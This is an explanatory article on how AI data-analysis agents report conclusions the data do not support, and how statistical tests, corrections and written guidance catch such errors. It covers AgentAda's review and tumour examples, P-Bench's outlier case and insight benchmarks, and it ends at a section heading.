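# Spurious insights from AI data-analysis agents, and how statistical guidance corrects them

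## How a data-analysis agent works, and what makes a difference a finding

A data-analysis agent is a language model that receives data and a question or goal, writes and runs code, and reports conclusions in ordinary language. Examples include the data-analysis mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Colab Data Science Agent. Someone who knows neither programming nor statistics can ask for an analysis in one sentence and get back charts, numbers and a paragraph of findings. Some of those findings are spurious insights, which are conclusions that the data do not support. For example, an agent can run its code without errors, compute two averages correctly, see that one is higher, and report the gap as a real difference when chance alone would often produce a gap of that size. Statisticians developed tests and rules for this problem long before language models existed. Researchers can test by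 experiment how often agents apply them unprompted, and how far written guidance corrects the agents that don't.

### From a file to a conclusion

*A Survey on Large Language Model-based Agents for Statistics and Data Science* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the common design. A language model writes code, a sandbox (an isolated computing environment with Python, R or a database program installed) runs it, and the results go back to the model, which can correct its code. The loop has six steps. The agent reads the data, usually the column names and some sample rows. It chooses a question, or turns a vague request into one that code can answer. It writes the code, runs it and reads the output. Then it writes the conclusion, or returns to an earlier step if the output looks wrong.

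An error message appears only if the code fails to run. If a user asks what distinguishes satisfied customers, the agent has to decide which columns to compare, over which rows and by what measure, and a poor choice runs without an error, just as a good one does. The agent then writes a conclusion, such as "Positive reviews are longer", which the interpreter doesn't check against the numbers the code printed. Most agents also have few checks of their own. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 systems in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* and found that most rely on plain code execution, with little feedback or error recovery.

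Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, counted wrong answers produced by code that ran. They gave 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks to DS-STAR, an agent that already checks its work in rounds, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of the 580 runs that scored zero, 405 (70%) were silent errors, meaning they ended in a normal-looking wrong answer with no report of failure. In one task, the agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. Its code joined the two tables without specifying which rows matched, so it paired every row of one with every row of the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a system of mechanical checks that, for example, refuses such a join until the agent states how the rows match. With RADAR, silent errors fell from 405 to 289, but errors in choosing the scope of the analysis fell only from 17.6% of delivered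 answers to 15.6%. This small change is unsurprising, since a mechanical check can catch a malformed operation but has little basis for detecting a sound operation that answers the wrong question.

Feedback from running the code helps less than its place in the loop suggests. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 (with its thinking mode off) 30 questions about Eurostat figures, three times under each of four conditions. With the question alone, the model got 28% exactly right. A card explaining the dataset's codes and units raised this to 51%. Allowing up to two more attempts after a failed run, with a diagnosis of the failure, raised it to 77%, but resending the original request without the diagnosis also produced 77%. An error message can help explain why code failed to run, but it doesn't show whether the code picked the right age group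 or the right measure of output.

Even in the last of these conditions, about one in five of the answers that ran was wrong. Some of these errors were in formatting. Of the 18 silent errors, six had the wrong shape, seven had the wrong unit, and five had wrong filters or wrong values.

All of these are wrong answers to questions with known answers. An agent can also get every number right and draw a conclusion that doesn't follow, a mistake that takes some knowledge of statistics to recognise. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) calls this a "conclusion error" and found it most prominent in inferential tasks (10.2%), where models misjudged significance. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) reports that coding agents misread p-values, chose the wrong statistical test, and in some runs ignored their own correct output when picking an answer.

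### A gap of two words

Suppose an agent is checking whether positive product reviews are longer than negative ones. It has 200 of each, and the positive reviews average 52 words while the negative ones average 50. In both groups the standard deviation, roughly how far a review's length typically is from its group's average, is 30 words. These numbers are made up, but an agent tested in 2025 did link longer reviews to positive sentiment on evidence that could not support the claim.

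In this sample they are, by two words. The user presumably wants to know about reviews in general, and there the test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no difference or relationship to find. Two samples of 200 will almost never have identical averages even if the null hypothesis is true. The standard error measures how much the gap between the averages would typically vary from one pair of samples to the next:

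30 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 3 words

Dividing the observed gap of 2 words by the standard error of 3 gives a test statistic, t, of about 0.67. This statistic determines the p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here p is about 0.5, so if positive and negative reviews have the same average length, about half of all samples of this size will show a gap of at least two words in either direction.

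An analyst compares p with a significance level, the p-value below which a result counts as significant. The level is usually 5%, and the analyst has to set it before looking at the data. A p of 0.5 is far above 5%, so the agent that writes "positive reviews are longer" has reported a spurious insight, even though its arithmetic is correct.

It would be just as wrong to write "review length is unrelated to sentiment". *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misreadings of these quantities, including that a non-significant result shows there is no effect. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps that the test would not reject at the 5% level, shows the problem more clearly than the p-value. It runs from about −4 to +8 words, so these 400 reviews are compatible with negative reviews being four words longer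 on average, or positive ones being eight words longer. People seem to interpret confidence intervals better, too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of studies on how people read statistical results, reports that respondents who see confidence intervals are less likely to declare flatly that an effect is present or absent.

Now give the agent 20,000 reviews in each group and leave everything else alone.

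| | 200 per group | 20,000 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between averages | 2 words | 2 words |
| Standard error | 3 words | 0.3 words |
| t | 0.67 | 6.7 |
| p-value | about 0.5 | about 0.00000000003 |
| 95% confidence interval | −4 to +8 words | 1.4 to 2.6 words |
| Effect size | 0.07 standard deviations | 0.07 standard deviations |

The gap is now highly significant, but it is still two words. Effect size is how large a difference or relationship is, apart from how certain it is. A common way to express it is to divide the gap by the standard deviation, which here gives 2/30, or about 0.07, a tiny effect. If lengths followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen positive review would be longer than a randomly chosen negative one about 52 times in 100. An agent that reports "a highly significant difference in length" is statistically correct but will still mislead most readers, who take "significant"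 to mean "large".

Greenland and colleagues also stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, not just the null hypothesis. One of those assumptions is that nobody picked this result for presentation because of its p-value. The calculation also assumes that the reviews are independent. If 20 enthusiasts each wrote ten of the positive reviews, the sample contains far less information than reviews from 200 separate customers would. The true standard error is then probably larger than 3, which makes the p-value from the standard formula too small. This problem can't be detected from the code, because the formula uses only the two averages, the spreads and the counts.

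### False alarms and missed effects

One p-value can't show whether an agent is reliable, so a researcher needs to test the agent on many datasets with known answers. One kind is null data, which are built so that the null hypothesis is true. For example, a researcher could shuffle the labels "positive" and "negative" at random among the 400 reviews, so that any remaining gap is due to chance. The false-positive rate is the share of null datasets in which the agent reports a finding. An agent that ran one proper test per dataset at the 5% level and reported only significant results would report a finding in about 50 of 1,000 shuffled datasets, while an agent that reported every gap it found would do so in nearly all of them.

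The second measure is the detection rate, which statisticians call power. It is the share of datasets with a real effect in which the agent reports a finding. Suppose positive reviews really are two words longer. With 200 reviews per group, a test at the 5% level will detect this difference only about 10% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,500 reviews per group. If the real difference were ten words, 200 reviews per group would be enough to detect it about nine times in ten. Evaluations need to report both rates, because an agent that never reported a finding would have a false-positive rate of zero but would miss every real effect.

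With a false-positive rate of 5%, much more than 5% of the reported findings can be false, though people often confuse the two percentages. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 possible relationships at the 5% level, 100 of them are real, and it detects 80% of the real ones. It reports 80 real relationships and 45 of the 900 that are not real, so more than a third of its 125 findings are false. This share rises as real effects get rarer, and a wide table of columns that nobody collected for any particular purpose may well contain few.

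### Correlation by values and by ranks

Many of the findings that agents report are correlations. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how close the points in a scatter plot lie to a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. For each row, take how far x lies from its average and how far y lies from its average, and multiply the two. Then add up the products and scale the total by the spread of both variables:

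r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

A rank correlation measures whether two variables rise together, computed from the order of the values. The usual one is Spearman's ρ, which is simply the Pearson formula applied to ranks. If there are no ties it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of rows and d is the difference between a row's two ranks. Five reviews, with a score for how positive each one is, show how it works.

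| Words | Rank | Sentiment score | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 30 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45 | 3 | 6 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 60 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 95 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Pearson's r for the same rows is 0.83. Five scores can fall in only 120 different orders, and 16 of those give a ρ of at least 0.8 or at most −0.8. A rank correlation this strong would therefore occur 13% of the time even if length and sentiment were unrelated (p = 0.13). A correlation coefficient is an effect size, so it needs a p-value or an interval, as the two-word gap did.

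If the longest review had 950 words rather than 95, r would change to 0.72, but ρ would stay at 0.8 because the review would still be the longest. de Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016) compared the two coefficients on simulated and real data in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*. They recommend Pearson for variables with few extreme values and Spearman where there are outliers or heavy tails. They also note that Pearson is the default in many statistical packages, so code that computes a correlation without specifying the method will often return Pearson, even if no one considered the choice. When values are tied, as star ratings often are, each tied row gets the average of the ranks it shares. The short formula for ρ then no longer holds, and ρ has to be calculated as the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

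### Many tests on one dataset

So far the agent has run one test. A real table might have 20 columns that could each relate to sentiment, and an agent can test them all in a single loop of code. This is the problem of multiple comparisons: running many tests on one dataset makes a chance finding likely unless the analyst corrects the threshold. With m independent tests at significance level α, and nothing real to find, the chance of at least one significant result is

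1 − (1 − α)^m

At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 14% for three tests and 40% for ten, according to a table in *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications*. For 20 tests it is 64%, so an agent that scans 20 meaningless columns and reports the "strongest driver" will more often than not have a significant p-value for it.

The Bonferroni correction, one of three standard corrections for multiple testing, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests and a 5% level, only a p-value below 0.0025 counts as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, but more real effects go undetected.

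The correction in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It provides the same guarantee as Bonferroni's correction and never yields fewer findings, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's apart from its simplicity.

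*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) changed the correction to limit the expected share of false findings among everything reported, accepting that a few will be false. The method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no bigger than its rank divided by m, times the chosen level. It declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

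Benjamini and Hochberg worked through 15 comparisons of deaths, bleeding and other events from a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. Nine of the 15 p-values were below 0.05. Three of those remain significant under either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction. The reduction in deaths (p = 0.0095) is not among the three, although it was a main conclusion of the trial report. It is significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, because the fourth-smallest p-value has to be below 4/15 of 0.05, which is 0.013. So whether the reduction in deaths counts as a finding depends on which kind of error the analyst set out to limit. *Control procedures and estimators of the false discovery rate* (Brinster, Köttgen and colleagues, 2018) advises the stricter kind of control when there are only a few hypotheses to test. It also notes that Benjamini-Hochberg assumes the tests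 are independent or positively related, which Bonferroni and Holm do not.

### What the statisticians' association said in 2016

A corrected p-value below 0.05 is not enough to settle whether a difference is a finding. The American Statistical Association (ASA) issued a formal statement on this in March 2016. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) sets out six principles, one of which is that nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a business decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. A conclusion "does not immediately become 'true' on one side of the divide", and the design of the study, the quality of the measurements and outside evidence also count. According to the statement, a p-value near 0.05 is by itself only weak evidence against the null hypothesis. Stuart Hurlbert objected to that wording in a comment under Amstat News' *ASA Releases ‘Statement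 on Statistical Significance and P-Values’* (2016), arguing that evidence can only be weak compared with something else, and that 0.05 is not weak next to 0.30.

Some statisticians went further and proposed dropping the phrase "statistically significant", but the American Statistical Association did not adopt that position. Its later *ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* defended p-values and significance tests as important tools when people apply and interpret them properly.

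The principle in the 2016 statement most relevant to agents is that reporting only the analyses that reached significance makes their p-values "essentially uninterpretable". The remedy is to disclose how many analyses the analyst ran and how they chose which to report. Trying several analyses of the same data and choosing which to report after seeing the results is called specification search. It can happen without bad faith, or even a formal test at each step. An agent does it when it drops some outliers, switches from one correlation to another and reruns its code until the output looks clean, and the p-value it finally reports does not reflect the earlier attempts.

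## AgentAda: longer reviews and positive sentiment

A real agent made much the same mistake as in the fictional example of the two-word gap between positive and negative reviews. *AGENTADA* (Abaskohi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a data-analysis agent that linked longer reviews to positive sentiment because the positive reviews in its data were slightly longer on average. When the same agent could use a library of written methods, it computed a rank correlation of ρ = −0.0061 and reported that length does not reliably predict sentiment. The paper uses this comparison to show what the library adds, and for the reviews that is fair. Another of its success stories, about tumours, looks more like a spurious insight that the library caused.

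### From a table to a list of insights

Researchers at ServiceNow, a business software company, and several Canadian universities released AgentAda in April 2025. Its main model is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A user gives the agent a table, a goal and a persona, which is a short description of the person who wants the analysis.

A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, first reads the column names, the data types and a few rows, and writes five basic questions. It then writes more advanced ones, each of which must require exactly one skill from a library of 74. A skill is a written procedure for a type of task. To build the library, the researchers collected notebooks from Kaggle, a site where analysts publish datasets and worked analyses. They kept only the relevant code and had a language model describe what each method does and when and how to apply it. The skills for correlation analysis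 are Pearson, Spearman and Kendall's tau (another rank correlation). Those for A/B testing include Student's t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages.

For each advanced question, the agent searches the library for the three closest skills and passes the selected one to GPT-4o. GPT-4o then writes code that applies the method, draws a chart and prints the key statistics. If the code fails, GPT-4o gets the error message and tries again, up to a limit of three attempts. To check that the finished code uses the intended method, GPT-4o reads it and identifies the skill it uses. GPT-4o then uses the chart and statistics to answer the question, and condenses the answer to at most two bullet points. In a final call, GPT-4o merges the answers to all the questions into insights about the dataset.

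On KaggleBench, the researchers' own benchmark of 700 Kaggle notebooks, the search returned a correct skill for 90% of questions. A skill counted as correct if it matched the label GPT-4o gave the question when the researchers built the benchmark, so the figure doesn't show whether the method suited the data.

### Two statistics for the same reviews

Without the library, the agent compared the average lengths, saw a small gap and reported a correlation between length and positive sentiment. Abaskohi and colleagues call the gap marginal and "statistically insignificant". They are probably right, but their discussion gives no p-value for the gap, and no averages or number of reviews to calculate one from. It also gives no p-value for the ρ of −0.0061. The skill changed which statistic the agent used, but it is unclear whether the agent tested that statistic for significance.

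A gap between averages and a rank correlation can disagree even if the agent computes both correctly. Take eight made-up reviews, four of each kind:

| Words | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | negative | positive | positive | negative | positive | negative | negative | positive |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The negative reviews average 45 words and the positive ones 100, but a single positive review of 300 words produces the whole gap. Without it, the positive reviews would average 33 words. Spearman's ρ uses ranks, so that review counts only as the longest of the eight. The ranks of the negative reviews add up to 1 + 4 + 6 + 7 = 18, and those of the positive reviews to 2 + 3 + 5 + 8 = 18. The average rank is therefore 4.5 in both groups, and ρ is exactly 0. The positive review is the longer one in 8 of the 16 possible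 pairs of a positive and a negative review.

Both numbers are right. The average shows how much text the positive reviews contain, while the ranks show whether a positive review is likely to be longer than a negative one. Most readers would take "positive reviews are longer" to mean the latter.

Even a t-test on the averages doesn't support a finding here. The gap of 55 words has a standard error of 68 words, so t is 0.81 and p is about 0.45. AgentAda's library already contained this test, so switching to ranks wasn't the only possible remedy. The agent's mistake was to report the gap without checking how easily chance could produce it. It is unknown whether a few very long reviews contributed to the gap in the real data, but extreme values can create a false relationship, as they do in the regression tasks of the next case.

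The rank correlation probably helped partly because it has a fixed scale. To judge whether a gap of a few words is large, the model has to consider the spread and the number of reviews, but a correlation of −0.0061 is clearly close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. This advantage disappears for middling values, since a coefficient of 0.2 could be solid evidence if it came from 5,000 reviews or noise if it came from 20.

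### How many reviews −0.0061 would need

If length and sentiment are unrelated, ρ varies from sample to sample with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of reviews. To be significant at the 5% level, ρ has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero:

0.0061 × √(n − 1) ≥ 1.96

n ≥ (1.96/0.0061)² + 1 ≈ 103,000

The same approximation gives a p-value and a 95% confidence interval for any number of reviews.

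| Reviews | p-value for ρ = −0.0061 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | −0.20 to 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | −0.068 to 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | −0.026 to 0.014 |
| 200,000 | 0.006 | −0.010 to −0.002 |

With 200,000 reviews, the correlation would be statistically significant but tiny, like the two-word gap. If half the reviews are positive, a randomly chosen positive review would be longer than a randomly chosen negative one about 49.6% of the time.

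With 10,000 reviews, the interval includes only correlations too weak to matter. With 100, it also includes modest correlations in either direction, so "length does not predict sentiment" would be an overstatement.

Length could help predict sentiment even if ρ were very precisely estimated at zero, because ρ only detects relationships that run in one direction. Suppose the negative reviews have 10, 20, 70 and 80 words and the positive ones 30, 40, 50 and 60. The rank sums are again 18 and 18, so ρ is 0, yet you could tell each review's sentiment from its length. Real reviews could plausibly tend toward this pattern, since unhappy customers may write either a single line or a long complaint. AgentAda draws a chart for every question, and a chart might reveal such a pattern where ρ would miss it.

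The corrected insight also includes advice to focus the analysis of customer feedback on the quality of the content rather than its quantity. That may be sensible, but a correlation between length and sentiment provides no evidence for it.

### Whether the prompts leave room for "nothing found"

The advice about content probably comes partly from the prompts, which the researchers printed in full. In the answer step, they told GPT-4o to uncover "as many interesting patterns and insights as possible". They also told it to look for trends, outliers, contrasts between groups, and "hidden or unexpected findings", to explain the root cause of significant findings where applicable, and to make the response actionable.

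The next prompt, which condenses the answer, contains the only check on the evidence for a conclusion. Before choosing a bullet point, the model has to verify internally that the point has quantitative support, such as percentages, counts, averages or variances. A gap between two averages passes this check because it is a number from the data. The prompts for answers and insights don't mention p-values, confidence intervals, sample sizes or the possibility that a difference is due to chance.

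If an insight fails the check, the model must "choose a stronger one". That works if the data contain a stronger one. On null data, the model would replace one false finding with another, probably the one with the most striking numbers. The limit of "up to 2" bullet points allows for none, but neither the instructions nor the examples describe an answer without a finding.

The final prompt calls for the "most impactful, relevant and actionable insights", each with a prediction or a recommendation, and gives the model two examples to imitate. In one, subscription cancellations peak at three months "Due to Low Early Engagement", and the evidence is that churn is 50% higher among users who don't interact with the onboarding emails. That difference doesn't establish a cause, because users chose for themselves whether to interact with the emails. People who have already lost interest in a service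 will tend both to ignore its emails and to cancel, so better emails might not reduce cancellations. The example also includes no group sizes and no test of the difference.

The agent can still report a null result. The version with skills reported one about the reviews, and Abaskohi and colleagues note that both versions use the same model and prompt for the final insights. But that version followed the format the prompt required and attached a recommendation to the null result. A line such as "if no difference is distinguishable from chance, report that" would at least have given the model an alternative. The researchers didn't test such a line, so their results can't separate the effect of the prompts from the model's own tendencies.

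### Causality tests on tumours

The tumour example appears next to the reviews, as an insight that the agent missed without skills. For this diagnosis task, the agent without skills fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and reported measures such as accuracy and recall (the share of malignant tumours the model detected). With skills, it ran Granger causality tests and reported that two size measurements, radius_mean and radius_worst, were statistically significant and causally relevant predictors of malignancy. Abaskohi and colleagues credit this version with "stronger clinical relevance".

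Granger causality is a method for time series. It compares two ways of predicting a variable y at time t:

1. y(t) from the earlier values y(t − 1), y(t − 2), and so on
2. y(t) from those values plus the earlier values x(t − 1), x(t − 2), and so on

The null hypothesis is that the second prediction is no better than the first. If the test rejects it, statisticians say that x "Granger-causes" y, which means only that past values of x help predict y. A third variable that affects x first and y later would give the same result. The agent also checked for stationarity, which means that a series' statistical properties stay the same over time.

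All of this requires observations ordered in time, and the researchers' account of the example mentions no dates or repeated measurements. The two column names match those in Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic), a public dataset popular in teaching. Each row describes one tumour, with measurements of cell nuclei from a single sample, and there is no column for time. If the agent used this dataset, the "earlier value" in its tests came from the row above, which describes a different patient's tumour.

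If the rows are in random order, each test has about a 5% chance of a significant result, however strongly radius and malignancy are related within a tumour, because one patient's tumour carries no information about the next patient's. If the order isn't random, for example because someone sorted part of the file by diagnosis, neighbouring rows will resemble each other and the tests may become significant for that reason alone. Shuffling the rows would reveal the problem, because it would change the Granger p-values but not the logistic regression coefficients.

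The agent may still have named useful columns, since malignant tumours in that dataset tend to have larger nuclei. But pathologists use large nuclei to recognise cancer, and nothing in the data suggests that they cause it. The simpler analysis, which the researchers use as the example of a missed insight, did not include this causal claim.

A second Granger example in the paper uses data that do have an order in time, monthly counts of airline passengers. The paper presents AgentAda's code as "methodologically correct" and code from a rival agent, ECA, as invalid. AgentAda's code copies the passenger series, shifts the copy by one month, and tests whether past values of the original help to predict the copy. They predict it perfectly, because each value in the copy is the previous month's value in the original. This would be true of any series of numbers, so the test can't show anything about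 air travel. The label on the resulting chart also reverses the direction of the test.

AgentAda's way of choosing questions probably encourages errors of this kind. The prompt for advanced questions requires each question to need a skill and instructs the model to reject any that GPT-4o could answer with basic reasoning. The model can therefore choose an impressive method whether or not the data suit it. For a table of telecom customers, the model proposed an A/B test of personalised offers against standard promotions and asked for an analysis of the results. The other questions about that table mention tenure, charges, payment methods and services, but no column that records which customer received which offer. Without such a column, an agent that answers the question has to substitute some other comparison for the experiment.

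So the library helped with one example and apparently harmed another. Both are single cases that the researchers picked for the appendix to illustrate the benefits of skills, and we can't estimate an error rate for either version of the agent from them. Later experiments measured more directly when written guidance helps.

### What the annotators compared

The main evaluation measured annotators' preferences. For each comparison, three of the 30 annotators, all with a background in data analytics, judged the answers from the two versions without knowing which was which. The comparisons covered 100 datasets, and the percentages are consistent with 900 judgements per rubric, with three people judging each of three questions per dataset.

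| Rubric | Better with skills | Better without | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of analysis | 48.78% | 27.67% | 21.22% |
| Relevance to goal | 31.33% | 17.00% | 49.22% |
| Persona consistency | 26.11% | 10.11% | 61.44% |
| Coherence | 48.78% | 27.78% | 21.00% |
| Answers question adequately | 42.67% | 25.22% | 29.67% |
| Plot conclusion | 42.00% | 23.44% | 32.33% |

In the remaining 2% or so of judgements, the annotators thought neither answer was good. The version with skills won on every rubric, and on depth by a wide margin. But none of the six rubrics measures whether a finding is statistically valid. Depth covers how far the analysis explored the data and whether it uncovered meaningful insights, and a confidently stated spurious insight might well seem meaningful. For the last rubric, annotators chose the result that "clearly wraps up the analysis with a solid takeaway", which seems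 to put an answer of "no detectable difference" at a disadvantage.

A careful annotator could have marked down an unsupported claim under "answers question adequately". Spotting one would have been hard, because the screen showed a chart, a written answer and a description of the dataset, and the instructions don't mention access to the code or the data. The researchers estimated that the task would take 1.5 to 2.5 minutes, presumably for each comparison.

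One of the preferred answers contains an error, yet AgentAda lists it among its examples of correct analytical reasoning. Asked how a setting called contamination affected an anomaly detector, the agent with skills answered that raising it from 0.02 to 0.06 increased the number of anomalies by 48%, and also increased the number of false positives. In common software this setting is the share of rows to flag, so tripling it should roughly triple the number flagged in the data used to fit the detector. Counting false positives also requires labels that mark the true anomalies. The agent without skills answered that more anomalies appeared but that the effect was hard to quantify, which is vague but claims less.

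To cover all 700 datasets, Abaskohi and colleagues used SCORER, a language-model judge whose prompt they tuned to bring its scores close to the human ones. SCORER uses the same six rubrics, and its tuned prompt lists "the complexity and sophistication of the analysis methods" as a consideration under depth, so a Granger test on tumour data would score well on that criterion. The prompt as printed also labels one answer "With Skills" and the other "Without Skills", labels the human annotators didn't see.

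SCORER favoured the version with skills by 53.3% to 22.3%, a larger margin than the 44.5% to 25.9% in the human evaluation. Two automatic judges without this tuning, G-Eval and LLaMA-Eval, found almost no difference (28.7% to 27.5%, and 28.2% to 26.1%). The researchers correctly take this as evidence that SCORER is better aligned with people, but it also means that the reported advantage depends a good deal on the judge's tuning.

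Questions with known answers give better evidence that skills help. On KaggleBench, the version with skills answered 90.6% of these correctly, and the version without them 82.6%. FactScore, which splits the output into single claims and checks each against the tables, gave 87.9 with skills and 76.1 without, using GPT-5 as the checker. These gains of eight to twelve points are useful, but neither measure tests whether a conclusion follows from the numbers. The known answers come from the conclusions and outputs of the Kaggle notebooks, so if a notebook presents a chance difference as a finding, an agent is marked correct for repeating it. FactScore checks a claim such as "positive reviews average 52 words and negative ones 50" only against the table, so the claim can pass even if the difference is due to chance.

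### Whether a false insight costs points

Benchmarks for insight discovery usually compare an agent's output with a list of reference insights. Whether a spurious insight lowers the score depends on whether the comparison starts from the agent's insights or the reference list. InsightBench (Sahu and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tables of mostly business data and 475 reference insights. In the AgentAda paper, the agent's G-Eval score on InsightBench is 81.7 with skills and 72.3 without. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *InsightEval*, criticise InsightBench for measuring only how many reference insights the agent's output matches and neglecting any erroneous insights it generates.

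A score of this type is a recall:

recall = average over reference insights of (the best match among the agent's insights)

An insight that matches nothing on the list doesn't affect the score, so an agent isn't penalized for adding more of them. Extra insights may even raise the score, because each is another chance to match something.

Zhu and colleagues revised the tables and reference lists into a new benchmark, InsightEval, with 1,000 insights. They also added a precision score, calculated by checking each insight the agent generated for a match on the reference list. An F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose a table has ten reference insights and matches are scored as either 1 or 0. One agent reports five insights, all on the list, and another reports the same five plus 15 spurious ones.

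| | Five correct insights | Five correct and 15 spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The two agents tie on recall, but F1 halves the second agent's score. A false insight therefore lowers an agent's score on InsightEval, but only because it is missing from the list. A true insight missing from the list lowers precision in the same way, and Zhu and colleagues introduced a separate novelty score to credit such insights.

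Recall therefore depends heavily on the list. To build it, the researchers required ten questions for every table, had a language model write and run code to answer them, and had people check the answers and insights for correctness and relevance. The procedure they describe includes no significance test. If a small gap between two averages got onto the list, an agent that tested the gap and did not report it would lose recall.

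The errors that Zhu and colleagues found in InsightBench hint at this. One of its reference insights states that the data are insufficient to identify trends in resource allocation for "Cost Reduction" goals. They classify it as irrational because "Cost Reduction" appears as a category in the table. But a category can appear in a table and still have too few rows, or too few dates, to show a trend. The insight may well have been wrong, but establishing that would require counting the rows.

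Newer work has continued to score by recall. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models large databases without a question and let them explore for as many rounds as they chose. A model extracted the benchmark's 2,058 checklist facts from doctors' notes, company reports and survey responses, and more than 50 domain experts helped screen them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall average, 47.73%. For the hospital and company databases, accuracy is the share of checklist facts that the agent's insights support, so an additional false insight doesn't change the score. For the third database, which contains wearable-sensor data, a judge model answers questions about each person's wellbeing with the agent's insights as context, and Liu and colleagues compare its answers with the survey results. A false insight can lower that score only if it leads the judge to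 a wrong answer.

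## P-Bench: a correlation created by a few outliers

A researcher in cancer genomics might ask whether tumours with more mutations also have higher purity, meaning that cancer cells make up a larger share of the sample. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, handled a question of this kind with a dataset in which a few tumours had extreme values. GPT-5.4 identified the outliers but still fitted a linear regression to all the data, and it reported a highly significant association. A test based on Spearman's rank correlation, the coefficient AgentAda used for the reviews, did not reject the null hypothesis.

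Unlike AgentAda without its library, GPT-5.4 ran a test, and its code worked. It also had the information it needed to doubt the result, but didn't use that information when choosing the method.

The researchers picked this single example to illustrate the problem. It comes from P-Bench, a benchmark of 425 such questions that they released in August 2026 to measure how often agents reach the wrong conclusion or p-value. They also trained a model, Fisher-R1, which used the rank test on the tumour question.

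### How one tumour can tilt a line

Take nine made-up tumours, with the mutation burden in mutations per million letters of DNA and the purity in percent:

| Burden | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 48 | 60 | 36 | 56 | 44 | 64 | 40 | 52 | 95 |
| Rank of burden | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Rank of purity | 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

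For the first eight tumours, the best-fitting straight line is exactly flat. The ninth changes that. A regression calculates the slope as

slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is the burden and y the purity. The average burden of all nine tumours is 10 and the average purity is 55. The ninth tumour is 44 above the first average and 40 above the second, so it adds 44 × 40 = 1,760 to the top of the fraction. The total is 1,980, and even the other 220 is there only because the ninth tumour has pulled both averages away from the other eight. Dividing by 2,220 gives a slope of 0.89, or almost one percentage point of purity per extra mutation.

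Pearson's r is 0.85. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the usual test statistic for a correlation:

t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²))

Here t is 4.2 and p is 0.004, so an agent that looked only at the regression output would see strong evidence of a relationship.

Statisticians measure the potential of a data point to move the line by its leverage:

leverage = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

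The ninth tumour has a leverage of 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. If its purity were 10 points lower, the fitted line would drop by 9.8 points at that tumour. If its purity were 20 instead of 95, the slope would be −0.59 with p about 0.03, a significant result in the opposite direction.

An agent has to look at the burden values themselves or refit the line without the ninth tumour. Checking which tumours lie far from the line won't reveal the problem, because the ninth tumour has pulled the line to within 0.8 points of itself, while four of the ordinary tumours lie more than 12 points from it.

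Using ranks limits the outlier's influence, as it did for the 300-word review. The ninth tumour's rank is only as far from the middle as that of the tumour with the lowest burden, so its leverage falls to 0.38. The squared rank differences add up to 84, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 84)/(9 × 80) = 0.3, with p about 0.4. If the ninth tumour had a purity of 20, ρ would be −0.3.

The outlier still affects ρ, which would be zero without it. A larger group of outliers could make even a rank correlation significant.

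### When a rank test is the wrong choice

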